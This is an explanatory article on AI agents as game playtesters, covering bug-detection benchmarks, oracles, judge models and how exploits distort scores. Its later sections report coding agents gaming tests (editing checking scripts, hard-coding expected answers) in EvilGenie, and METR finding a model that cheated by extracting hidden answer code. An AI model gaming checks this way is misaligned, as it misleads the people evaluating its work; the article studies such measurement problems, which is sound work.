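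Researchers usually have the model describe what it expected and what happened instead. A mismatch between the two becomes a bug report.

### One model plays and another checks its reports

Ayush Maniar and Eryk Banatt of Riot Games tested this in November 2026 in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*. Their agent, Buddy, plays *Dogwood*, a fantasy role-playing game. The game is unpublished, so the models can't have read about its quests. Buddy gives commands such as "talk to this character" and receives the results mostly as text, though it can also take screenshots. To report a problem, it records the expected behaviour, the observed behaviour and whether the problem stops it from continuing. The software adds the character's position, the state of the quest and the latest screenshot.

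The test has 48 groups of quests, each with one version that contains a planted bug and one that doesn't. Of the planted bugs, 37 break the game's mechanics or progress. The other 11 are design faults, such as misleading directions or a quest log that gives away a twist. A bug can also affect balance, as when a key item appears in 0.5% of attempts instead of 50%. A written check would need the intended rate to catch this, but a model might judge that needing about 200 attempts to get one item is absurd.

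A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged each report using the source code, the list of planted bugs and the full session record. It could confirm a report only with evidence from the session; a matching entry on the list was not enough. The table shows counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Playing model | Planted bugs found, out of 48 | Reports | Confirmed | False | Unresolved | Precision | Distinct unplanted bugs |
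|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 36 | 33 | 3 | 0 | 91.7% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 74 | 71 | 2 | 1 | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 67 | 66 | 0 | 1 | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 56 | 50 | 6 | 0 | 89.3% | 10 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon found the same number of planted bugs, but about one in nine of Argon's reports was false. Both had 45 minutes per session, while Luna and Sol had 30, so the extra time may explain some of Astra and Argon's lead.

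Over half of Astra's confirmed reports were about unplanted bugs. Each planted bug appeared in only one of a model's 96 sessions, and the researchers removed repeats within a session, so the 31 planted bugs Astra found account for 31 reports. The other 35 reports describe 11 bugs, some of which appeared in several of Astra's quests. The judge assessed these reports from the code and the record of play, without a list of known bugs, which is closer to the situation of a studio that doesn't know its bugs.

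### What the recall figure combines

Astra reported 31 of the 48 planted bugs, a recall of 65%. This figure counts any bug Astra never encountered as a miss, so it depends on both reaching bugs and recognising them. Astra's recognition rate for the bugs it encountered could be anywhere from 65%, if it encountered all 48, to 100%, if it encountered only the 31 it reported.

An agent's judgments can also affect how much of a quest it reaches. A session ends as soon as the agent reports a blocking problem, so a false report prevents it from finding anything later in the quest. To measure recognition separately from reach, the researchers could log whether each session met the conditions that trigger its bug.

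The quests without planted bugs may still contain other bugs, so an agent that reports nothing in one may have missed a real bug, and an agent that reports something may be right. Because they have no set of cases known to be bug-free, Maniar and Banatt measure false reports as a share of all reports, rather than the share of bug-free cases in which an agent reported a bug.

### TITAN's oracles

TITAN, from *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), uses the older model GPT-4o and needs its judgement for only some kinds of bug:

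- **Crashes:** a monitor catches unhandled exceptions and forced exits, so no judgement is necessary.
- **Hangs and stuck quests:** after 20 actions without progress, the model receives the game's state, a screenshot and the recent actions. It suggests causes and other things to try, and decides whether a bug is likely and what evidence supports that. If progress still doesn't resume, TITAN files a report.
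- **Logic bugs:** TITAN looks for inconsistencies between the history of play and the task, and passes them to an expert.
- **Slowdowns:** a timer compares each action or task with its usual duration. An action that normally takes one second but now takes ten, for example, triggers a report.

One quest sometimes advanced after the player had defeated only five of the six required enemies. The stuck-quest check did not detect this bug because the quest was still advancing. Human testers who defeated all six enemies never triggered it, and according to the paper, testers also sometimes moved on without noticing the mismatch.

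The researchers tested TITAN on ten tasks in each of two commercial online games, using bugs from the developers' records. They compared it with Wuji, with a basic language-model agent called ReAct, and with three professional testers who were new to both games. TITAN found 15 bugs, but the paper's figures for the others disagree:

| Tester | First game | Second game, counted by task | Second game, counted by bug type | Total |
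|---|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 9 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| ReAct | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 or 10 |
| Wuji | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 or 7 |
| Human testers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 or 3 |

The paper also reports an 82% detection rate for TITAN "across the nine bugs", but no whole number of bugs out of nine gives 82%. The figure matches nine out of 11, and the rates for the other testers (about 45% for Wuji and ReAct and 18% for human testers) also fit a total of 11 bugs in the first game. So 82% is probably the result for that game alone, though TITAN leads by either count.

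That lead is weak evidence of better judgment, because 11 of TITAN's 15 bugs were crashes, and every tester that triggered a crash detected it. Two more were hangs, and only two were logic bugs. The human testers completed every task but visited just 27% of the recorded states in the first game and 41% in the second, so they probably missed many bugs because they never reached them. The trials that removed parts of TITAN always kept the oracles, so they don't measure what the oracles contribute.

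TITAN's false-alarm rate was 30%. Most of the false alarms came from the simplified description of the game that the model receives. This description can also hide small errors because it gives health, for instance, only as high, medium or low.

### Finding bugs with and without the design documents

*GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested many more models on 30 small games with 124 bugs. AI agents built the games, and three professional testers confirmed the bugs. Before each action, the agent playing the game considers what should happen. If something else happens, it tries to reproduce the problem and reports it only if it is confident enough.

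The best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason at length before answering. With 500 steps per game, it found 35.48% of the bugs (44 of 124) from the player's position. With the design documents and source code, it found 48.39% (60 of 124). Every model did better with the documents and code, which suggests that knowing what a game is supposed to do helps. But an agent can also use the documents to decide where to test, so the improvement may come partly from reaching more bugs.

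The number of steps mattered at least as much. With the documents but only 50 steps, the same model found 25% of the bugs. Claude found most of the easy bugs, which are visible at a single moment, within about 300 steps. It was still finding hard ones near the 500-step limit, because these require noticing a contradiction between moments far apart in play.

Jiang and colleagues report only recall, arguing that missed bugs hurt a studio more than false reports, which people can filter out. When the benchmark was built, the three testers rejected 254 of the 378 candidate bugs an agent had reported, about two thirds, which gives some idea of how much filtering might be needed. The remaining 124 became the benchmark. Because an agent had already reported all of them, the benchmark is unlikely to contain many bugs that language models can't notice at all, and a less selective set might be harder.

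GPT-6 Astra is newer than any of these models, but its 65% in *Dogwood* isn't directly comparable with Claude's 48%, because the games, bugs and time limits were different.

Other recent results, collected by Luo and colleagues, also depend heavily on the task. In PlaytestArena, an agent plays 200 browser games and judges them against written criteria. It agreed with people on 87.9% of the criteria, and its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.66. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 64% of the criteria. Another test asked models to find faults in interactive 3D worlds. Six small models exploring with a stronger reviewer succeeded on 55.9% of the tasks, the reviewer alone on 54.9%, and people on 83.4%.

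### Judging from video alone

A model that watches a recording of a game has to judge from the footage alone, whereas an agent playing the game can try an action again. The benchmark VideoGlitchBench, from *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding*, tests how well models judge recordings, using clips that last 19 seconds on average. The model has to describe each glitch in its own words and mark when it begins and ends.

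The best model without extra help had an F1 score of only 26.01%. The benchmark appeared in April 2026 but tested models that were already old, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so current models may do much better. The clips came from a forum where players post glitches, so the score doesn't measure how often a model would raise false alarms during hours of ordinary play.

Some events are hard to judge without knowing the game. A boat flying through the sky, for example, may be a physics error or part of a fantasy world. The researchers' own system, GLIDE, first summarises the whole clip to give the model some context, then has the model compare the case for a glitch with plausible explanations from within the game. GLIDE also joins separate sightings of the same fault. On average, it raised the F1 score of six openly available models from 14.47% to 36.05%. This comparison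 was only one of several changes, so it may not account for most of the improvement.

### Bug, design choice or clumsy play?

The flying boat illustrates the general objection that a model may accept a real bug as a design choice. Its general knowledge makes this more likely, because the model can use it to explain almost anything. Games contain magic doors, hidden passages and lifts that go sideways, so a character who passes through a wall might have used any of them. None of the tests above measures how many of the missed bugs an agent saw but took for design choices.

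A model can also report its own mistakes as faults in the game. During a fight with skeletons, a program Buddy had written kept attacking an enemy that was already dead. Buddy checked the state of the fight and corrected the program, but a less careful agent might have reported that the enemy couldn't be damaged. Later, Buddy went to a building it had taken for an inn and found a burned house. It corrected its notes, but another agent might have reported a missing innkeeper.

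*Dogwood* also has real faults that look like clumsiness. In one session, Buddy got stuck between a cart and a large rock because the rock's collision shape didn't fit the navigation mesh. Buddy got free after several attempts, but the fault was worth fixing because other characters could get stuck there too.

Maniar and Banatt calculate Astra's precision of 98.5% without counting reports about problems that exist only in the agent's tools. This is reasonable for measuring how well the model judges the game, but a studio would still receive those reports.

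Agents that use a mouse or keyboard are especially likely to make such mistakes, because they may miss a small button or press it too late. Luo and colleagues recommend comparing the state before the input, the action the game actually carried out, and the game's response. If the game never received the click, the button may be fine. Repeating the action helps with occasional slips, but an agent that has misunderstood the controls will probably fail every time.

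### Can one model check another?

A second model can filter out some of these mistakes, but it may make the same ones. Suppose an agent files 100 reports, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and the second model accepts all the right ones. If it also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, it confirms 82 reports. If it makes most of the same mistakes as the agent and accepts 80% of the wrong ones, it confirms 96. A researcher who counted every confirmed report as correct would calculate the agent's precision as 82% in the first case and 96% in the second, though it is 80% in both.

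In the *Dogwood* test, GPT-6.1 Sol judged reports from four players, including itself. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that language models may prefer their own output, but the *Dogwood* results don't show clear favouritism. Sol rejected two of its own 74 reports and none of Astra's. It rejected the largest share from Google's Argon, but it also rejected 8% from OpenAI's Luna. Maniar and Banatt don't compare Sol's verdicts with those of human judges, which would be a more direct test.

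Giving the judge extra information is probably a better safeguard than using a separate model as the judge. For example, an agent may report an empty chest as a bug when the code shows that the agent emptied it earlier. But the judge reviews only the agent's reports, so it never considers a bug that the agent mistakes for normal behaviour.

In *GBQA*, a checking model does a simpler task: it decides whether a report describes a bug on a known list. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.903, where 1 is perfect. This supports using the model to score the benchmark, but it is weaker evidence that the model could decide whether an unfamiliar report is true.

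Programmed checks can catch errors that two models share. In SWE-Game, a benchmark described by Luo and colleagues, people labelled the behaviour of 100 games built by AI agents. Measured against those labels, programmed checks had a balanced accuracy of 92.59%, compared with 78.41% for a model that watched video. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on working and broken behaviour, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The two methods can also expose different faults. A video may show a character picking up a sword that never enters the inventory, or the inventory may be right while the picture is wrong. A person or another model must still specify the correct result for a programmed check.

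### What would a model need to report the lift?

A model could recognise the lift bug as the character passes through the wall, but only with evidence from that moment. An agent like Buddy might receive only the result of an action, such as "you are now near the exit". Video helps only if the model looks at enough frames. GPT-4o, which drafted the descriptions for VideoGlitchBench, received two frames per second. If the character were inside the wall for a tenth of a second, sampling at that rate would catch it only about 20% of the time.

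Physical evidence of a bug is more obvious when the character ends up somewhere strange. TITAN found a bug that let a character pass through walls and floors into an empty void because the game had not loaded some collision data. The lift, by contrast, leaves the character on an ordinary floor beside the exit.

Detecting the bug at that point requires knowing what the lift was supposed to do. If the model predicts that the lift will carry the character to an upper platform, arriving next to the exit contradicts that prediction. An agent that states its prediction before stepping onto the lift is more likely to detect the bug than one that looks for an explanation afterwards. A timer like TITAN's could also flag the 12-second finish, although the examples in the TITAN paper are all delays.

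The model also needs information about the intended route to classify the shortcut as a bug rather than a lucky discovery. In the test by Gordillo and colleagues, for example, climbing a slope to a platform was a fault only because the designers intended the lift to be the only way up. Sestini and colleagues supplied such information by demonstrating the intended routes. A language model could get it from a sentence in the design notes, such as "the player must pass through the gate to reach the exit".

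Source code can show where the wall and the exit are and how the lift moves, but it may not show whether the designer wanted a shortcut there. A judge with the code could confirm that the lift pushed the character through a solid wall and still be unable to decide whether players should be allowed to finish that way.

Whether the model reports a bug also depends on its instructions. If its only task is to finish the level quickly, the lift counts as a success and nothing in the task calls for a report. The model would have to check for problems even in its best runs.

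## How do unnoticed exploits distort what an algorithm is credited with?

If nobody checks an agent's best runs, an unrecognised bug can earn the agent too little credit or too much. A testing agent that rides the lift through the wall has put the game into a broken state, as its developers wanted. But if no oracle recognises the bug, the run is logged as one more completed level with no bugs, and the agent gets no credit for finding it. An agent trained to finish levels quickly can produce the same 12 seconds of play, and its developers will credit it with skill that it may not have.

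Suppose a speed-seeking agent takes 55 seconds by the normal route and 12 seconds by the lift, which it uses in 30% of its runs. Its average time is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 12, or about 42 seconds. A rival that never uses the lift takes 50 seconds. The first agent is therefore about 8 seconds faster on average, although it is 5 seconds slower by the normal route.

Once somebody knows about the lift, they can repair it and run both agents again, which reverses the ranking. If an agent used the lift throughout its training, however, its new score may be much lower than it could have achieved by training in a working game, because it never practised the rest of the level.

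### Comparing two testing agents

Comparisons between agents can also be misleading when oracles miss bugs that the agents reached. Suppose agent A reaches 40 bugs and its oracle recognises 25% of them, while agent B reaches 20 and its oracle recognises 60%. A is then credited with 10 bugs and B with 12, although A reached twice as many. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if the agents swapped oracles and each oracle's recognition rate stayed the same.

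| Agent and oracle | Bugs reached | Share recognised | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with its own oracle | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| B with its own oracle | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| A with B's oracle | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| B with A's oracle | 20 | 25% | 5 |

A reaches twice as many bugs as B, but B looks better because it finds 12 bugs with its own oracle, while A finds 10 with its own. A studio that chose an agent by these totals would pick B. The best combination is A with B's oracle, but a study that paired each agent only with its own oracle would not test it.

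However, an oracle's recognition rate may change after a swap, because it also depends on the bugs. Suppose both agents use the same crash monitor, which recognises every crash and nothing else. If 10 of A's 40 bugs are crashes and 12 of B's 20 are, the monitor again reports 10 bugs for A and 12 for B. Researchers therefore need to record which bugs each agent reached as well as how many it reported. A single recall figure, like the one in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, doesn't show how many bugs the agent never reached and how many it reached but the oracle didn't recognise.

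### When reaching counts as detecting

Some evaluations assume that recognition always succeeds. In Block Maze, which Nouwou Mindom and colleagues took from the Wuji study, an agent detects a bug by arriving at a marked cell, so the probability of recognising a bug after reaching it is 1 by definition.

Nothing goes wrong at an ordinary marked cell, so a real oracle would have nothing to recognise. Some marked cells lie inside obstacles or outside the maze, where a position check could catch the agent, but the experiment doesn't test such a check.

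The same assumption affects a more striking result. In *Harnessing Pre-trained Generalist Agents for Software Engineering Tasks*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh (2023) adapted agents that had already learned to play many Atari games to Block Maze and *Ms. Pac-Man*. They report that some versions detected 85% more bugs than agents trained from scratch for the task. In Block Maze, detecting more bugs means visiting more of the marked cells.

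Whether such a lead would hold in a real test depends on which extra bugs the agent reaches. Suppose one agent reaches 20 bugs and another reaches 37, which is 85% more. If an oracle recognises a quarter of each set, the second agent still finds 85% more. But if the 17 extra bugs are all silent, both agents find the same number.

Counting a bug as detected once the agent reaches it is reasonable when the bugs are crashes, as the TITAN results in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* showed. It is also reasonable in a study meant to measure only exploration, as long as nobody cites the number of "bugs detected" as evidence that the agent can test a game without help.

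### Measuring each step separately

Researchers can measure how well oracles recognize bugs by giving several oracles the same recorded runs, so that an agent that explores well can't make its oracle look better. The Polynomaly benchmark used this design, with detectors evaluating the same policies. The recordings must include the data each oracle uses, such as images for a vision model and positions for a speed check.

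To measure how well agents reach bugs, researchers can keep the oracle fixed and change the agent. But if the agents reach different kinds of bug, the results still depend partly on which kinds the oracle can detect, as the crash monitor example shows. It is better to have the game record every bug that an agent reaches, whether or not the oracle reports it.

*World of Bugs* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2022) makes this possible for planted bugs, because its labelling camera shows when a bug was visible even if the oracle missed it. Researchers can also switch bugs on and off from outside the game, which lets them test an oracle on the same level with and without a bug. In one built-in level, an agent can get stuck at the bottom of a lift shaft after a particular sequence of actions. Researchers could count the agents that get stuck there, then give the recordings to different oracles and count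 how many of these cases each one reports.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares different detectors on the same set of results, although its agents wrote programs instead of playing games. Each agent received difficult programming problems and a folder containing the test cases and the script that checked its answers. An agent could cheat by editing the script or by writing a program that simply returned the expected answers.

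Seven language models then judged the same 308 submissions from two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Each flagged between 7 and 12 cases of cheating. The paper gives the true number as 12, although its tables of human verdicts add up to 11.

Two of the judges, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, each reported 12 cases, but GPT-5 had three false alarms and Haiku had four. A researcher who used only one judge might attribute a high or low count to the coding agents when it was partly due to the judge.

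### Nearly a million points in *Q\*bert*

In *Q\*bert*, a 1982 arcade game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolutionary algorithm, based on work from the 1970s, on *Q\*bert* and seven other Atari games.

In each round, the algorithm makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network and has each one play the game. It then combines the 50 highest-scoring copies to produce the next network. The algorithm measures success only by the game's score, so it cannot distinguish good play from exploiting a bug that awards points.

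The researchers trained three networks for each game and evaluated each one on 30 further plays. They did the same with a newer evolutionary algorithm developed at OpenAI. These are the average scores in *Q\*bert* after the longer of two training periods:

| Training run, ordered by score | Simple algorithm | OpenAI's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
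| Lowest | 5,137 | 4,300 |

On these figures alone, the best network from the simple algorithm seems to play about 20 times as well as its rival. But when the researchers watched the networks play, they found two strange strategies.

In one of them, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns the agent enough points for an extra life. The agent then repeats the trick.

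In the other strategy, the agent completes the first level normally and then jumps around, seemingly at random. The platforms start to blink, and the game awards a huge number of points without moving on to the next level. The agent collects close to a million before the time limit ends the session. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why this happened.

The network triggered the bug in only eight of its 30 plays. It scored nearly a million points in each of those eight, which accounts for almost all of its average score of 263,242. Its scores in the other 22 plays were low, so the average is far above its typical performance.

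The published table contains a clue to this: the standard deviation is 433,050, much larger than the average. When scores can't fall below zero, such a large spread suggests a few enormous scores among many small ones. Reporting the median, the middle score of the 30, would have removed the undeserved credit but also hidden the evidence of a bug. Watching the recordings was a more direct way to find it. The bug appeared in 8 of 30 plays, so someone who watched ten sessions chosen at random would have had about a 95% chance of seeing it.

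The other strategy would have been harder to spot from scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't link it to a particular training run, but the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) puts the previous record for such algorithms at around 24,000, so neither average would have looked suspicious.

The two papers also describe the jump differently. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life and earns it back. According to Lehman and colleagues, a known bug keeps the game from counting the death as a lost life. If the game fails to subtract a life, an oracle that simply checks the number of lives would catch the fault. But if the game subtracts the life and then awards another, every rule has worked as written, and someone has to decide whether the designers would accept the result.

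### How much one bug can change a comparison

The effect of the *Q\*bert* bug also depends on how researchers combine their results. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared the two algorithms with a statistical test that uses only the order of the scores, so a score of a million counted only as higher than the others. The simple algorithm did significantly better in nine of the 24 comparisons and worse in seven, with no clear difference in the other eight. The bug affected just one comparison, so the paper's conclusion that the algorithms were competitive hardly depends on it.

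A plain average across the eight games would have put the simple algorithm far ahead, with about 34,500 points for its best runs compared with 3,300 for OpenAI's algorithm. Without *Q\*bert*, the averages are about 1,800 and 1,900, which puts OpenAI's algorithm slightly ahead. The tenfold lead would have come from eight plays of that one game. Averaging points from different games is a poor method anyway, but this example shows how far a single exploit can distort a summary.

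As a tester, however, the same network deserves more credit than its typical scores suggest. Lehman and colleagues report that the blinking platforms were a previously unknown bug. After decades of play, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, weren't aware of it. The algorithm reached the bug without identifying it as one, which people did by watching.

### What makes people look

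Lehman and colleagues collected many similar stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. Two of them show how differently suspicion can start.

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

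He found no mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The software had learned to create forces too large for the computer to store. The values overflowed, and the simulator sometimes treated the force as zero. Because zero force puts no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, these attempts got perfect scores, even though they would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

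In the other case, Moriarty and Miikkulainen investigated because a result was poor. They were evolving neural networks to move a robot arm to a point in the air, and after they changed the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and discovered that its main motor no longer worked, so it couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. The network had learned to swing the whole robot round by moving the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, repeating this until the arm reached the target.

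The arm completed its task, so someone who checked only whether it had reached the target would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the fault because training was slow. If the network had learned the trick as quickly as it usually learned to use the motor, they might never have watched the arm.

### Which exploits get published

If people mainly investigate surprising numbers, exploits that produce ordinary ones will rarely appear in the literature. In a racing game, an agent that finishes a lap in two seconds will attract attention, but an exploit that cuts the average lap from 62 seconds to 60 looks like a small improvement in driving. Crashes and visibly absurd behavior are also overrepresented, crashes because a monitor can report them automatically and absurd behavior because it is easy to remember and makes a good story.

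Published collections involve further selection. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call "greatest hits". This selection suits their purpose of showing that evolution can surprise researchers, but makes the collection a poor guide to how common each kind of exploit is.

Suppose researchers' programs contain 10 spectacular exploits and 90 modest ones. People notice 90% of the spectacular exploits and publish 80% of those, but notice only 10% of the modest ones and publish 10% of those. The literature will then contain about seven spectacular exploits and one modest one. A reader would conclude that nearly all exploits are spectacular, when only a tenth are.

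The collection fits this pattern. When an account of an exploit mentions what first made the researchers suspicious, the cause is usually an unexpectedly good result, such as a tenfold jump in score or the sudden appearance of many perfect programs, though the robot arm is an exception.

Another possible explanation is that exploits that raise the score a lot really are the most common, because these algorithms keep whatever raises the score. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to examine runs regardless of their scores.

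Gabor and colleagues came close to doing this with their coding agents, because their language-model judge examined submissions whether or not they passed the tests. On ordinary problems, reviewers confirmed five clear cases of cheating by three agents. At least two of these submissions failed even the tests that the agent could see, because it had hard-coded the answers to only a few of them. In another case, the agent had altered the checking script, but its program was correct and would have passed anyway.

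A search limited to suspiciously good results would probably have missed those three cases. This supports the idea that looking only at high scores gives a distorted sample, but five cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and the reviewers didn't read every submission that the detectors had passed as legitimate.

### Estimating how many exploits nobody saw

Researchers can use the overlap between two independent reviews to estimate how many exploits both missed, as a studio can for bugs. Ecologists count fish in a similar way and call the method capture-recapture.

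Suppose one review finds 20 exploits, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The estimated total is:

N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together, the reviews found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different exploits, which leaves an estimated five that neither noticed.

This is probably too low, because both reviews tend to miss the same quiet exploits. The table shows how they could produce the same results even if there were 75 exploits.

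| | Obvious exploits | Quiet exploits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the recordings | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Found by the first review | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Found by the second review | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Expected in both | 9.6 | 0.4 | 10 |

The expected overlaps assume that the reviews are independent within each group. For the obvious exploits, the expected overlap is 12 × 12 / 15 = 9.6. The reviewers still have 25 exploits between them and estimate that five are missing, but the real number is 50. Exploits that neither reviewer could recognise would not change any of these counts, however many there were.

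Choosing two very different reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If one looks for visual faults and the other reads logs of money and items, they may find few of the same exploits even if each is thorough in their own area. If one found 20 exploits, the other found 15, and only two were found by both, the formula would estimate a total of 150, which could be far too high.

The reviewers also have to agree on what counts as the same exploit. If one lists "walks through the wall beside the lift" and the other lists "finishes in 12 seconds", they may be describing one exploit or two. When the overlap is small, one such decision can change the estimate considerably.

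When shared blind spots are the main concern, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate also covers only the runs that the reviewers examined, so it does not account for exploits that the agent never reached.

### When an exploit is harmless or legitimate

One reply is that many exploits don't matter. If a player finishes a single-player game by going through a hole in a wall, nobody else loses anything, and the developers may decide not to fix it. Bergdahl and colleagues define a game exploit as a bug that gives a player an unfair advantage. That unfairness is hardest to ignore in games with other players.

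Some strategies that look like exploits are good play. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The best network in Chrabaszcz and colleagues' experiment made a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, scoring many points quickly. Programs trained by reinforcement learning use a similar strategy. This tactic produces the kind of sudden jump in score that should make a reviewer suspicious, but it follows the rules and takes skill.

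The example from the game *Alien* is less clear. A network picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and scored points by killing them as they arrived. A designer might see this as clever use of the item or as the result of an oversight that spoils the game.

How researchers classify these cases can matter more than which detector they use. Gabor and colleagues distinguished clear cheating from partial solutions, such as a program that solves small versions of a problem properly but always answers zero for large ones. On ordinary problems, Claude Code clearly cheated in 2.1% of its submissions, and another 20.7% were partial solutions. Counting both as exploits would raise the rate from 2.1% to 22.8%. The researchers considered partial solutions undesirable but acknowledged that some people might prefer a best effort to no solution.

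The lift may do players no harm, but a 12-second finish that relies on it is poor evidence that an agent can run and jump well. If the purpose of a contest is to reach the exit by any means, however, the lift is a valid method and 12 seconds is the correct result. People who compete to finish games as fast as possible often deal with this by keeping separate records for runs with and without glitches.

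Separate figures can also show how much an evaluation depends on this choice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts:

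| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the possible range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting every cheat as a failure can also understate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly.

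If METR had detected none of the cheating, it would have counted all of those attempts as successes and had only the highest estimate. Any cheating it missed still counts as success in all three rows.
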